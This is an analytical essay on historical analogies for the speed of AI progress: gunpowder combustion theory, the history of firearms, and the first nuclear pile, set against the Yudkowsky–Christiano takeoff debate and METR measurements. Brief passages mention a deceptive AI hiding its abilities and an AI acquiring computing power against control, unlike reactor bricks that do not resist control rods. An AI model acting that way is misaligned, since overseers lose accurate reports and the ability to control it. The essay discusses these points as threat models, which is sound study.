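# Gunpowder, Nuclear Chain Reactions and Industrial Revolutions as Analogies for the Speed of AI

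## What is being compared when people argue about the speed of AI?

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast those effects will come. Nobody has seen them yet, so many forecasters argue from earlier changes. Some cite gunpowder and the first nuclear reactor because their reactions are self-sustaining, or the atomic bomb because a single test seemed to change the world at once. Economists more often cite the Industrial Revolution, which lasted about a century in Britain, or electricity, which took decades to spread. These comparisons support opposite forecasts, in good part because they compare AI to different sorts of thing.

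### Transformative AI, timelines and takeoff

Forecasters usually call the change they have in mind transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected four published definitions of the term and found them all somewhat ambiguous. They then looked for what past transformations have in common and settled on practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

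Irreversible changes differ in breadth and size. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but not most of daily life, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would call an AI system with that kind of effect "narrowly transformative". They use "transformative AI" for AI that changes nearly every part of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. "Radically transformative AI" would have to change the long-run trends in human welfare, as the Industrial Revolution did. These labels can cause confusion because most forecasters use "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative AI". Someone who predicts transformative AI by 2035, meaning a change like electricity, doesn't necessarily disagree with someone who rejects that prediction because they take the term to mean a change like the Industrial Revolution.

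A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists several early ones in *The Singularity*. The statistician I. J. Good expected a machine far beyond human intellect by 2000, and the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

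Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or effect, and its speed is measured by how long that period lasts. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. A prediction of when human-level AI will arrive, called a timeline, is separate from a prediction of takeoff speed, so a person could expect human-level AI in 2080 and still expect the takeoff to last a week.

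### Growth, jumps and uptake

Arguments about takeoff tend to conflate how fast AI ability grows, whether it jumps, and how fast society adopts AI. Each can vary independently of the others.

A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance that puts a measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by one point a year and one new system adds ten points at once, the discontinuity is about ten years. Growth can also be very fast without a discontinuity. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, illustrates this with the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

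Whether progress appears to jump also depends on how it is measured. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog account of a debate discussed below, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, but only an observer with the right metric could know that.

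AI may be adopted at a different speed from the one at which its abilities improve. A company may have a car that drives itself safely and still wait years for regulators to allow it on the road. Anyone who measured AI by its contribution to the economy would see little during those years, even though the car could already drive itself.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good made the classic case for very fast growth in ability. He had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, and Muehlhauser (2012) traces a first version of his argument to 1959. The famous version appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. The argument runs as follows.

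1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, so the improvement would repeat, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
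5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints the proviso about docility; Chalmers, like many others, ends the quotation just before it.

The argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Good thought an intelligence explosion would follow "unquestionably". Chalmers shows that it requires a further assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine more intelligent than any human exceeds its makers by some margin. If it can build a machine that exceeds it by at least the same margin,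 and every later machine can do the same, then the machines' intelligence will eventually pass any given level.

Chalmers regards this thesis as the most promising one to attack. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, which could greatly change the outcome. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as at the start, roughly the multiple that Chalmers suggests as a mark of superintelligence. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Both series start with the same 10 per cent gain, so an observer who saw a machine build one better machine could not tell which series was under way.

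Good's argument also doesn't specify how long each generation of machines takes. Chalmers treats timing separately, as a "speed explosion". If AI designers double the speed of computers every two years as they experience time, and then run on the faster computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits would stop this process at some finite speed, though perhaps one far above the human level.

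Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that growth of this kind would last long enough to matter. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of chip makers' research fell eighteen-fold, and they kept Moore's law (the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years) going only by using far more labour and capital. This is good evidence of falling returns, but it does not settle Good's case, because chip makers had to hire their extra researchers, while in Good's scenario the machines do the extra research themselves. Whether that extra research would outweigh the falling returns is an open question.

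### Four kinds of analogy

The historical comparisons fall into four kinds, and none of them bears on growth, jumps and uptake all at once.

| Kind of analogy | Usual example | What it can inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical process | Burning powder, nuclear fission | How fast ability would grow, and at what threshold, if AI research followed a similar equation | Whether AI research does follow one |
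| The record of one invention | The atomic bomb | Whether ability jumps | How fast a whole economy takes something up |
| A change of the whole economy | The Industrial Revolution | How fast the joint effect of invention and uptake builds | Which of the two set the pace |
| The spread of a technology among users | Electricity | How fast society takes a technology up | How fast the technology itself improves |

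Unlike the other comparisons, physical processes serve as models rather than precedents. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) opens his analysis of self-improving AI with the first nuclear pile, and adds in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy. He uses the pile as a simple example of a quantity whose growth causes further growth, not as evidence about how hard AI research is.

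Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology ever produced a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Changes that large seem to have come from clusters of technologies, together with other social factors. So a person who compares AI with the bomb and a person who compares it with the Industrial Revolution already disagree about whether AI is one invention or a family of them, even before they discuss its speed.

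Debaters who ignore these differences end up in what *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* calls "reference class tennis". One side says that AI is an economic transition, and those are slow. The other says that AI is an invention like the atomic bomb, which was fast, and the exchange can continue indefinitely. Yudkowsky's favourite cases include the bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Paul Christiano, his opponent, prefers the agricultural and industrial revolutions, world output, and the steady improvement of ships, computers and chess programs. Both lists could be accurate, because Yudkowsky's consists mostly of single inventions, where one would look for jumps, while much of Christiano's concerns whole economies, where the jumps of individual inventions average out.

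### Sudden, fast or gradual

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Nate Soares, its president, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will advance suddenly. They call such an advance a "hard takeoff" or, less formally, "FOOM". *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, the record of a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano in September 2021, presents Yudkowsky's view that general AI will arrive as a phase change. He thinks that decisive inventions come from finding a missing idea, as when the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew rather than enlarging one that had failed to fly.

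He also argues from human evolution. About seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. The same fraction of the history of AI since the 1950s is about one year. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting for science or technology, so a large improvement could remain unused for a very long time, whereas AI companies look hard for anything that makes their products more useful. This reply seems right and greatly weakens the chimpanzee example, but it does not address the argument from self-improvement.

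Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks change will be continuous, with no sudden jumps, but faster than people can comfortably respond to. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make, so somebody will make it earlier, and that slightly worse versions of very powerful AI would already transform the world. He accepts that AI which improves AI will lead to runaway growth, but he expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it.

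Christiano turned this view into a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year interval before the first two-year one. Output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. The four-year interval has to finish first because any four years that contain a one-year doubling will also show a doubling. An economy that went straight from 3 per cent growth to 100 per cent would contradict the prediction. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

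Christiano called his own view "slow takeoff", which has misled many readers. Davidson, who broadly agrees with him, expects AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but it would still seem fast to any government.

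Yudkowsky pointed out a weakness in the test: world output depends on how widely AI is used as well as on what it can do. If regulators hold back useful early systems, or a deceptive AI hides its abilities, output may stay flat while ability climbs smoothly. The test would then indicate a sudden takeoff even though the technology had improved gradually. The test does show how much warning people would get. Under Christiano's view, governments and companies have time to experiment with weaker systems, while under Yudkowsky's, the safety work has to be finished in advance.

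In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades, because organisations have to turn new methods into products, learn to trust them and rearrange their work around them. This is mainly a claim about adoption, so a year of startling new models would not refute it, just as a year of slow sales would not refute Yudkowsky's claims about AI capabilities.

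### The measured pace in 2026

The growth of ability, at least, is measured regularly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, pays skilled people to do software tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, and gives the same tasks to AI models, as *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. It was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, a doubling roughly every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months, against 165 days on its older set of tasks. The longest time horizons are much less certain. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of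 such tasks for the best models. The people in the original study also had to stop after eight hours, so that study has no timed human successes on longer tasks. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks and testing set-up for *Time Horizon 1.1*, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent.

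## Does gunpowder show a sudden change or a slow one?

An ability that doubles every four months improves smoothly but may still change faster than a government can keep up with. Gunpowder is a popular analogy for this kind of change because it burns continuously yet seems to go off all at once. It is also used to illustrate slow change, since about four centuries passed between the earliest surviving recipes and the guns that regularly brought down castle walls. Both accounts are accurate, because how fast gunpowder burns has no bearing on how long the invention took to develop.

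### Ignition as a balance of heat

Gunpowder, or black powder, is a mixture of potassium nitrate, charcoal and sulphur. The nitrate supplies oxygen, so the powder can burn without air. Many nineteenth-century chemists assumed that a combustible substance started to react at a fixed ignition temperature and did not react at all below it. On that view, ignition would be a sudden change from no reaction to burning.

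In the 1880s, the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff argued that combustion reactions go on at every temperature, only more slowly in the cold (Semenov, 1942, *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*). The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up, while some of the heat escapes to the surroundings. Ignition happens at the temperature where the heat released first matches the heat lost, and this depends on the vessel as well as the substance. Gunpowder has no single ignition temperature. Reza, Ibrahim and Vaitekunas (2013), in *Investigation and Analysis of an Explosion at the GOEX Black Powder Manufacturing*, report that it ignites within five seconds at 427°C, but can ignite by itself after a long time at any temperature above 200°C.

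Nikolay Semenov, a Soviet chemist who later won a Nobel Prize, put van 't Hoff's idea into mathematics in 1927–28, before he had read him. *Theory of deflagration and fronts of tunneling in molecular magnets* (2012) gives the model as a single equation, in which the temperature rises at a rate set by the heat from the reaction minus the cooling. With the usual expressions for both, it becomes

$$\frac{dT}{dt} \;\propto\; A\,e^{-E/RT} \;-\; \alpha\,(T - T_0)$$

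Here T is the temperature of the mixture and T₀ is the temperature of the walls. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy molecules need to react, and R is the gas constant. The heat released scales with A, and α measures how easily heat escapes. The heat released rises very steeply with temperature, while the heat lost rises linearly.

The table uses illustrative numbers to show how this produces a threshold. The walls stay at 700 kelvin, and E/R is 20,000 kelvin. One unit of heat is the amount the reaction releases at the temperature of the walls.

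| Degrees above the walls | Heat released | Heat lost, better cooling | Heat lost, weaker cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2.21 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 4.69 | 4.40 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 6.72 | 5.50 | 5.00 |

With the better cooling, the mixture warms until it is about 20 degrees hotter than the walls and stays there. With cooling only 9 per cent weaker, the reaction releases more heat at every temperature than the vessel loses, and the mixture gets hotter until the fuel runs out. Every quantity in the equation changes smoothly, but a small change in the cooling can determine whether the mixture settles at a steady temperature or explodes. A spark can also cause an explosion, because even with the better cooling, a mixture heated to more than about 33 degrees above the walls will go on heating itself.

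At the critical point, the straight line of heat loss just touches the curve of heat release. *Combustion Synthesis of Materials for Application in Supercapacitors* gives the ignition temperature T as T₀ + RT²/E. In the example this is about 726 kelvin, so the mixture ignites when it is only 26 degrees hotter than its walls.

The column for weaker cooling also shows why an explosion may come late. At around 25 degrees the heat released exceeds the losses by less than 0.2 units, so the mixture warms slowly there before it speeds up. Semenov's Nobel lecture, *Some problems relating to chain reactions and to the theory of combustion* (1956), mentions delays of several minutes or even hours. The vessel would be warm and quiet during that time, but a chemist who knew the reaction's constants could calculate the delay in advance.

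But passing the threshold doesn't always lead to a sudden rise. *Safe Curing Limits of Thick Composite Shells* compares weakly and strongly temperature-dependent reactions in materials that heat up as they harden. If the dependence is weak, the peak temperature climbs gradually as conditions pass the limit, but if it is strong, the temperature rises very fast after a long wait. So knowing that AI helps to build better AI isn't enough to forecast how sudden the change would be. That would depend on how steeply research speeds up as the systems doing it improve, which forecasters can't learn from the gunpowder analogy.

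Such a threshold can also arise from causes other than heat. Semenov also describes reactions in which reactive fragments of molecules produce more of the same fragments while the walls of the vessel remove them. If the fragments disappear faster than they multiply, phosphorus vapour can sit with oxygen for days with no trace of a reaction. A tiny increase in pressure or in the size of the vessel may then start the reaction. Similarly, a chain reaction in nuclear fuel grows only if fission produces neutrons faster than they are lost.

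### What grain and confinement do to the speed

Gunpowder usually burns by deflagration, in which each burning layer heats the next until it ignites. The flame moves more slowly than sound. In a detonation, a shock wave runs through the material faster than sound and ignites it by compressing it.

The speed of deflagration varies widely. *A Comprehensive Review of Black Powder* (Sasse, 1985) describes powder pressed into small solid sticks, with glue on the sides so that they burned from one end. The flame advanced about one centimetre a second. Along a line of loose grains in the open air, it moved at 63 to 74 centimetres a second. Gluing the grains to a plastic sheet cut the speed from about 60 centimetres a second to 20, and placing two such sheets face to face brought it back to 60, because jets of hot gas and particles from each sheet lit the other. The speed changed because burning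 grains could light their neighbours more easily in some arrangements than in others, while the chemical mixture stayed much the same.

In a gun the hot gas can't escape, so the pressure builds and the flame reaches the whole charge quickly. *Firearm Examiner Training*, a course for forensic specialists, describes test shots in which finer powder gave higher pressures than the same quantity of coarser powder, and treats this as evidence that makers can control the burning rate through grain size. Even gunpowder may detonate under extreme confinement. Reza and colleagues cite reports of fine powder reacting at more than 630 metres a second in heavy steel pipes, over 60,000 times the speed of the flame in Sasse's sticks.

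Other fuels show the same sensitivity. Semenov reports that a spiral of wire along the inside of a glass tube made a flame of carbon monoxide and air travel about a thousand times faster by stirring the gas and enlarging the burning surface. That mixture detonated only after his colleagues added one per cent of hydrogen. "AI will go off like gunpowder" is a vague forecast because powder can take about two seconds to burn along a stick the length of a finger joint or can detonate in a steel pipe, depending mostly on how it is arranged.

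### Fuse, fountain and firecracker

In late 2023, a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum where people often discuss risks from AI, used this range of speeds to describe three ways AI development might go. The slowest is a fuse, which burns steadily and which anyone can put out. It represents contained experiments on models whose training data never mention humans or computers. The second is a sparkle fountain, a firework that looks wild but is designed to burn slowly, and a person could stamp it out at some risk. The contributor put the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, in this class. The third is an M80, a powerful firecracker that burns too fast for anyone to intervene, so all the safety measures have to be in place before someone lights it. This class would include AI systems that modify copies of themselves, and a laboratory that automated its research and pressed on faster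 than its staff could check the results.

The gunpowder metaphor is meant to show that the old argument over whether progress is continuous or discontinuous matters less than it seems. A firecracker burns continuously on a short enough timescale, but the person holding it cares more about whether it burns faster than they can respond.

The European Union's AI Act allows a rough test of this claim. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, became enforceable in August 2026. If the length of software tasks that models could manage doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold over those 24 months, for example from one hour to 64 hours, or about eight working days. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The increase is about 48-fold with METR's figure of 131 days and about 11-fold with its older figure of seven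 months.

By this measure, AI progress already outpaces ordinary legislation, even without a discontinuity or runaway self-improvement. But legislators chose the two-year wait, and companies' duties under these rules began a year before the enforcement powers did. Laws also don't need to change with every doubling. A duty to test each new model before release still covers a model 64 times as capable, provided somebody still knows how to test it, though a rule about one particular ability may soon be out of date. Four months is also plenty of time for a company that can withdraw a model within hours. Whether AI progresses too fast for people to respond therefore depends on whether the response must come from a parliament, a regulator or an engineer.

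People can also manage the risks of processes that are too fast to stop. In June 2011 an explosion destroyed the mill that broke pressed powder into grains at the GOEX factory in Louisiana, probably after a piece of quartz struck a metal part. Reza and colleagues report that operators ran the mill remotely, earth banks and distance separated the buildings, and staff had instructions to leave at once if there was a fire. Nobody died, and the only injury was a minor one from a fall during the evacuation. The comparison with AI needs caution, though, because these precautions came from long experience with accidents, and powder makers could recover and learn from explosions that destroyed one building at a time.

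*Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a very steep curve looks like a step from far away but is "fundamentally different". The distinction is sensible, and Semenov's model supports it up to a point. The reaction already runs at low temperatures, so a chemist can measure it there and work out where the explosion will come, which would be impossible with a true jump. Continuity is therefore very useful to someone who studies the powder beforehand, though it may not help someone holding a lit firecracker. AI researchers can similarly take measurements from weaker models, but they have nothing as dependable as Semenov's equation for making predictions from them.

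The gunpowder analogy cannot show how far AI could go. A firecracker holds a fixed amount of powder, so the energy of its explosion is set before anyone lights it, and the reaction soon ends when the fuel runs out. Semenov's basic model leaves out this loss of fuel. *Thermal instability and runaway criteria* (2012) calls this the "infinite pool approximation" and warns engineers against relying on it in systems where the reactants run low. Burning also heats the remaining powder but doesn't improve it, whereas in Good's intelligence explosion each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Nobody knows what would run out first in that process, though one possibility is good ideas, which Thorstad argues become harder to find. Gunpowder can illustrate how a continuous process runs out of control, but it offers no reason to think that AI research would keep accelerating itself for long.

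### From the recipe to the siege gun

The history of gunpowder as a weapon moves at an entirely different pace.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 9th century | Chinese alchemists discover gunpowder |
| 1044 | A Chinese military manual records the earliest surviving formulas |
| 1132 | Defenders of the Chinese city of De'an use fire lances |
| About 1288 | Usual date of the oldest surviving metal hand gun, from north-eastern China |
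| 1326 | Earliest known European picture of a cannon |
| 1340 | A powder mill is at work in Augsburg |
| Early 15th century | European makers begin to form powder into grains |
| 1449–50 | A French army with strong artillery retakes Normandy in about a year |
| 1494 | Charles VIII of France takes mobile siege guns into Italy |
| Early 16th century | Italian engineers build low, thick fortresses with angled bastions |

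The fire lance was a tube of gunpowder on the end of a spear. It fired once, throwing flame a few metres, and later versions also threw bits of metal or pottery. Makers then strengthened the tube, first with better bamboo and then with metal, and fitted the projectile to the bore so that less gas escaped around it. By the late thirteenth century, the device had become a gun. No single step was especially large, and the gun emerged about 250 years after the first written formulas for gunpowder.

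Europeans had guns soon afterwards. Sasse dates gunpowder mills to 1340 in Augsburg, 1344 in Spandau and 1348 in Legnica. For most of that century, guns were of limited use against stone walls, and armies kept their stone-throwing engines. This was partly because the powder was a loose dust that absorbed moisture, separated into its ingredients in transit and packed down so tightly that flame could not easily pass through it. In the fifteenth century, makers learned to corn the powder by wetting it, pressing it into lumps and breaking these into grains. Flame could then spread through the gaps between the grains, and the same weight of powder could fire a heavier ball. Sasse's results for sticks and loose grains show much the same effect under modern conditions.

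Makers found all this by trial and error. Van 't Hoff explained ignition more than eight hundred years after the formulas of 1044. Sasse calls powder-making an "art form" that had developed without science, in which operators judged the mixture by its colour and smell. He adds that in the 1980s the same ingredients and procedure still gave batches that burned at different speeds. Reza and colleagues say that the formulation and processing have changed very little in a thousand years. This understates the importance of corning, but most of what people call the gunpowder revolution was a change in guns, walls and armies rather than in powder.

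Tall medieval walls were easy targets for the improved guns. The bastioned fortress, or *trace italienne*, had low ramparts backed with earth to absorb shot, and projecting corners from which defenders could fire along every face. Where rulers could afford such fortresses, sieges became slow again within a few decades. An observer in 1500 who extrapolated from the recent success of artillery would have wrongly predicted the end of fortification.

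### Historians and the "military revolution"

Historians agree on most of these dates but disagree about whether the changes amount to a revolution. Michael Roberts, a British historian of Sweden, introduced the idea of a "military revolution" in a lecture in Belfast in 1955, and dated it to between 1560 and 1660. Dutch and Swedish commanders arranged their musketeers in shallow lines and drilled them to keep up a steady fire. Drill required permanent, trained troops. Armies also grew, and rulers had to create the taxes and offices needed to support them. In Roberts's account, the new way of fighting helped to create the modern state.

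Geoffrey Parker agreed that there was a military revolution but gave it a different cause and length. His 1988 book dates it from 1500 to 1800 and puts the bastioned fortress at its centre. Surrounding such a fortress and starving it out took far more men than storming a castle, so these fortresses caused armies to grow. Parker added that forts overseas and heavy guns on ships helped Europeans build their empires.

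Jeremy Black doubted both versions. He thought the most important growth in European armies came between about 1660 and 1710, after Roberts's revolution was over. He also thought stronger governments made the larger armies possible, rather than the other way around. If he is right, the pace of military change depended more on politics than on gunpowder.

Three specialists with much the same evidence estimate that the gunpowder revolution lasted 100, 300 or 50 years. They disagree largely because they count different things, whether tactics, fortresses or the size of armies. A forecaster who uses "the speed of the gunpowder revolution" as a data point for AI therefore has to choose among estimates that differ by up to a factor of six.

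In the 1990s, Clifford Rogers combined the two views by borrowing the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, where it means long periods of little change interrupted by short bursts of rapid change. He counts several military revolutions in Europe, including those of infantry in the fourteenth century, artillery in the fifteenth and fortification in the sixteenth. The infantry revolution owed more to pikes and longbows than to guns. The artillery revolution took only a few decades. Henry V of England needed about six months to starve the city of Rouen into surrender in 1418–19. Thirty years later, the French retook all of Normandy in about a year. Guns were not the only reason, since many towns surrendered willingly, but people who remembered both campaigns would have noticed the difference.

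Rogers's account seems the most useful of the four for arguments about AI, because it explains how the same history can look both slow and fast. Gunpowder took four centuries to become decisive in sieges, but the final shift happened within one soldier's career. Slow progress over the first three centuries was therefore poor evidence about the next few decades. It was also no evidence that a burst was coming. Rogers found his pattern by looking back, and it can't predict when the next burst will come.

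Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) extends the comparison to China. The Ming dynasty, which came to power in 1368, relied heavily on guns, and Andrade finds that China was not generally behind in using them at that time. European guns moved ahead between about 1450 and 1550. Chinese armies then copied and adapted Portuguese weapons and stayed roughly level with European armies until the eighteenth century, after which the gap became very wide.

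Andrade's main explanation is war. Guns improved in China while its states and dynasties were fighting for survival and stagnated during long periods of peace, above all in the century before the Opium War of 1839. Chinese city walls were also far thicker than European ones and had cores of packed earth, so there was less reason to build huge guns to batter them. If Andrade is right, the time guns took to develop depended at least as much on how hard people were trying as on how difficult the inventions were. AI companies are trying very hard, so the slower periods in gunpowder's history are a doubtful guide to the pace of AI research.

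### Thirty years in Japan

A finished technology could also spread quickly. In 1543 Portuguese travellers landed on the Japanese island of Tanegashima with matchlock guns, which fire when a burning cord touches the powder. The lord of the island bought two and ordered a smith to copy them. Japanese smiths were making guns within a year or so. In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga used a large force of gunners, 3,000 by traditional accounts, to break the attacks of the Takeda army at Nagashino. Historians dispute that number and the story that his men fired in rotating ranks, but they accept that guns had become a normal part of Japanese warfare in little more than thirty years.

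Japan had good metalworkers and was in the middle of a long civil war, so its lords were able to make guns and had reason to want them. They also received a gun that other people had spent centuries improving. The thirty years in Japan therefore measure adoption, while the four centuries before the French guns in Normandy include both invention and adoption. After the civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, Japanese guns changed little for two hundred years, much as we would expect from Andrade's argument.

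### A third revolution in warfare?

AI researchers have also used gunpowder as a measure of importance. DW's *Technologies that revolutionized warfare* describes a 2017 letter in which more than 100 AI experts asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The experts warned that such weapons could be "the third revolution in warfare", after gunpowder and nuclear arms. AI and robotics researchers had used the same phrase in a 2015 open letter.

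Being on this list doesn't imply a particular speed of change. Gunpowder took several centuries to change warfare, while the United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test. Short histories tend to obscure this difference. For example, DW dates armies starting to use basic cannons to the sixteenth century, about two hundred years too late, which makes the gunpowder revolution look much quicker than it was.

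The 2017 letter also warned that autonomous weapons would let wars proceed faster than people can comprehend. That may well be correct, but faster fighting doesn't imply that the weapons will transform armies quickly. Gunpowder burned in an instant in the fire lances of 1132, yet it transformed armies slowly.

The slow part is usually reorganisation. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, wrote that "technology makes possible the revolution", but that it takes place only when armed forces develop new ways of operating and often new organisations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the German army, which put its tanks into their own units instead of tying them to infantry. Similarly, Roberts's musketeers needed drill before their guns could have their full effect.

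For autonomous weapons, Japan after 1543 is probably a better precedent than China after 1044. Armies already have the electronics, aircraft and factories they need, and a working program is much easier to copy than a gun barrel. An army at war might therefore adopt autonomous weapons in years rather than decades, and spend most of that time on training, command and learning to trust the machines.

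## Could AI research have a critical mass, as nuclear fuel does?

Nuclear fuel has a sharper threshold than gunpowder, because a single number determines whether its reaction grows or dies out. Alan Turing (1950) compared minds to it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, while answering the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, an idea put into a machine gets a response and then dies away, like the sound of a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared this to a small atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called, where a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that soon fades. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would keep growing until it destroyed the pile.

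Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may build a whole theory from one idea. He asked whether people could make a supercritical machine, but he didn't claim to have an argument that they could, and he called this passage and the one after it "recitations tending to produce belief". He was writing about ideas multiplying within one mind. Good later applied the chain-reaction analogy to machines that design better machines, which is the version people argue about now.

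### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of 330 tonnes of graphite blocks with about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium dioxide inside. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The rest escape from the pile or are absorbed by atoms that don't split.

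The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A pile that starts with 1,000 fissions has 1,000 × k in the next generation and 1,000 × kⁿ after n generations. If k is below 1, every chain of fissions eventually dies out, but uranium atoms occasionally split spontaneously and start new ones. Each spontaneous fission leads to k more, then k², then k³, so a chain averages 1/(1 − k) fissions, counting the first. That is 10 fissions if k is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. A pile with k below 1 therefore settles at a steady rate of fission, which is higher the closer k is to 1.

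Fermi's team saw this happen, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. They controlled the pile with wooden rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and drew one rod out six inches at a time. Each time, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down.

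At that point k was 1.0006, so the number of fissions took about 1,155 generations to double. Most neutrons complete a generation in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and if all of them had done so, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling took two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are delayed, which means that fragments of split atoms may release them many seconds after the fission. Counting only the other neutrons, which physicists call prompt, k was 0.9946. The prompt neutrons could not sustain the reaction alone, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed ones arrived.

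This left Fermi plenty of time to react, but only while k stayed within a narrow range. If he had raised k by roughly another 0.65 per cent, the prompt neutrons alone would have sustained the reaction. Beyond that point, which physicists call prompt criticality, the neutron count can double faster than anyone can push a control rod back in.

### What Yudkowsky takes from the pile

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the nuclear pile to distinguish the speed of research from the speed of what it produces. Physicists took years to build a working pile, but once they had one, its chain reaction ran at the speed of neutrons. Slow AI research likewise doesn't guarantee that a self-improving AI would be slow. He also argued that an AI in which each improvement triggers 1.0006 further improvements on average would behave very differently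 from one in which each triggers 0.9994, even if its builders got from one to the other in small, steady steps.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses k as a metaphor for the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky sketches three scenarios. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each small gain takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually takes over more of the economy's mental work and the world economy's doubling time falls to between a month and a year, as the economist Robin Hanson has predicted. If the prompt k is far above 1, the result is an explosion, because the AI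 can reinvest its gains immediately by rewriting its own software or obtaining more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He also points out that AI could be harder to control than uranium, because an AI that runs short of computing power might look for another way to get it. By contrast, when somebody pushes a cadmium rod into a pile, the bricks don't push it out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons.

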